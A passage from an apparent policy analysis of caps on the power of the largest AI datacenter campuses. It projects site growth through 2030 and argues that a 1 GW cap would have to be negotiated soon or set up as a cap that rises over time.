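| From the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 | 0.3 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.3 GW |
| From the end of 2027 to the end of 2028 | 0.4 GW | 1.0 GW | 1.4 GW |
| From the end of 2028 to the end of 2029 | 0.3 GW | 0.5 GW | 1.0 GW |
| From the end of 2029 to the end of 2030 | None | 0.5 GW | 1.0 GW |

In the middle and high cases, waiting through 2028 adds three to five times as much power to the largest site as waiting through 2027. The period when delay adds little is shorter if the cap counts computing capacity rather than power. Developer QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is due to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now. On either measure, waiting until about September 2027 would add little to the largest site.

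The power shortage may then start to ease as the engines and turbines that companies have already ordered arrive. A site with 5 GW of IT power would need about 7.8 GW of generators to run off-grid, roughly a tenth of the 75 GW of on-site power on order for AI campuses. If an owner who had been waiting for power received that much in one or two years, and had the permits, gas and chips, the site could grow faster than in the high case. The slow growth of 2027 would then be a poor guide to how much the largest campuses could grow during a later delay.

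Governments would also find a cap harder to impose by then. A company still waiting for turbines might accept a limit on a site it can't yet power. Once it has paid for the generators, as SoftBank has partly done, and signed a ten-year contract for pipeline space, it has much more to lose and will probably ask for an exemption or compensation.

Negotiations could easily outlast the period when delaying a cap does little harm. The START treaty took nine years of intermittent talks. The MIRI draft would give countries another 120 days after it takes effect to move their chips to declared sites. So governments that want a cap of 1 GW in force by the autumn of 2027 would have to start negotiating now. The blog post on Continuations favors an early agreement partly because a slowdown would give the United States time to fix its energy policies, including permitting, before it needs more power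 for growth.

A rising cap would partly address felipecalerof's concern about stopping too early. He prefers limits that increase at a rate governments can adjust as they learn more. For example, a cap could start at 2.3 GW of IT power in May 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin is due to be complete, and rise by 0.5 GW a year. This path is close to the middle case, so the cap would restrict companies little if generators, permits and gas continued to arrive slowly. If one owner got enough power for the high case, the cap would limit the site to about 3.6 GW at the end of 2030 instead of 4.9 GW.
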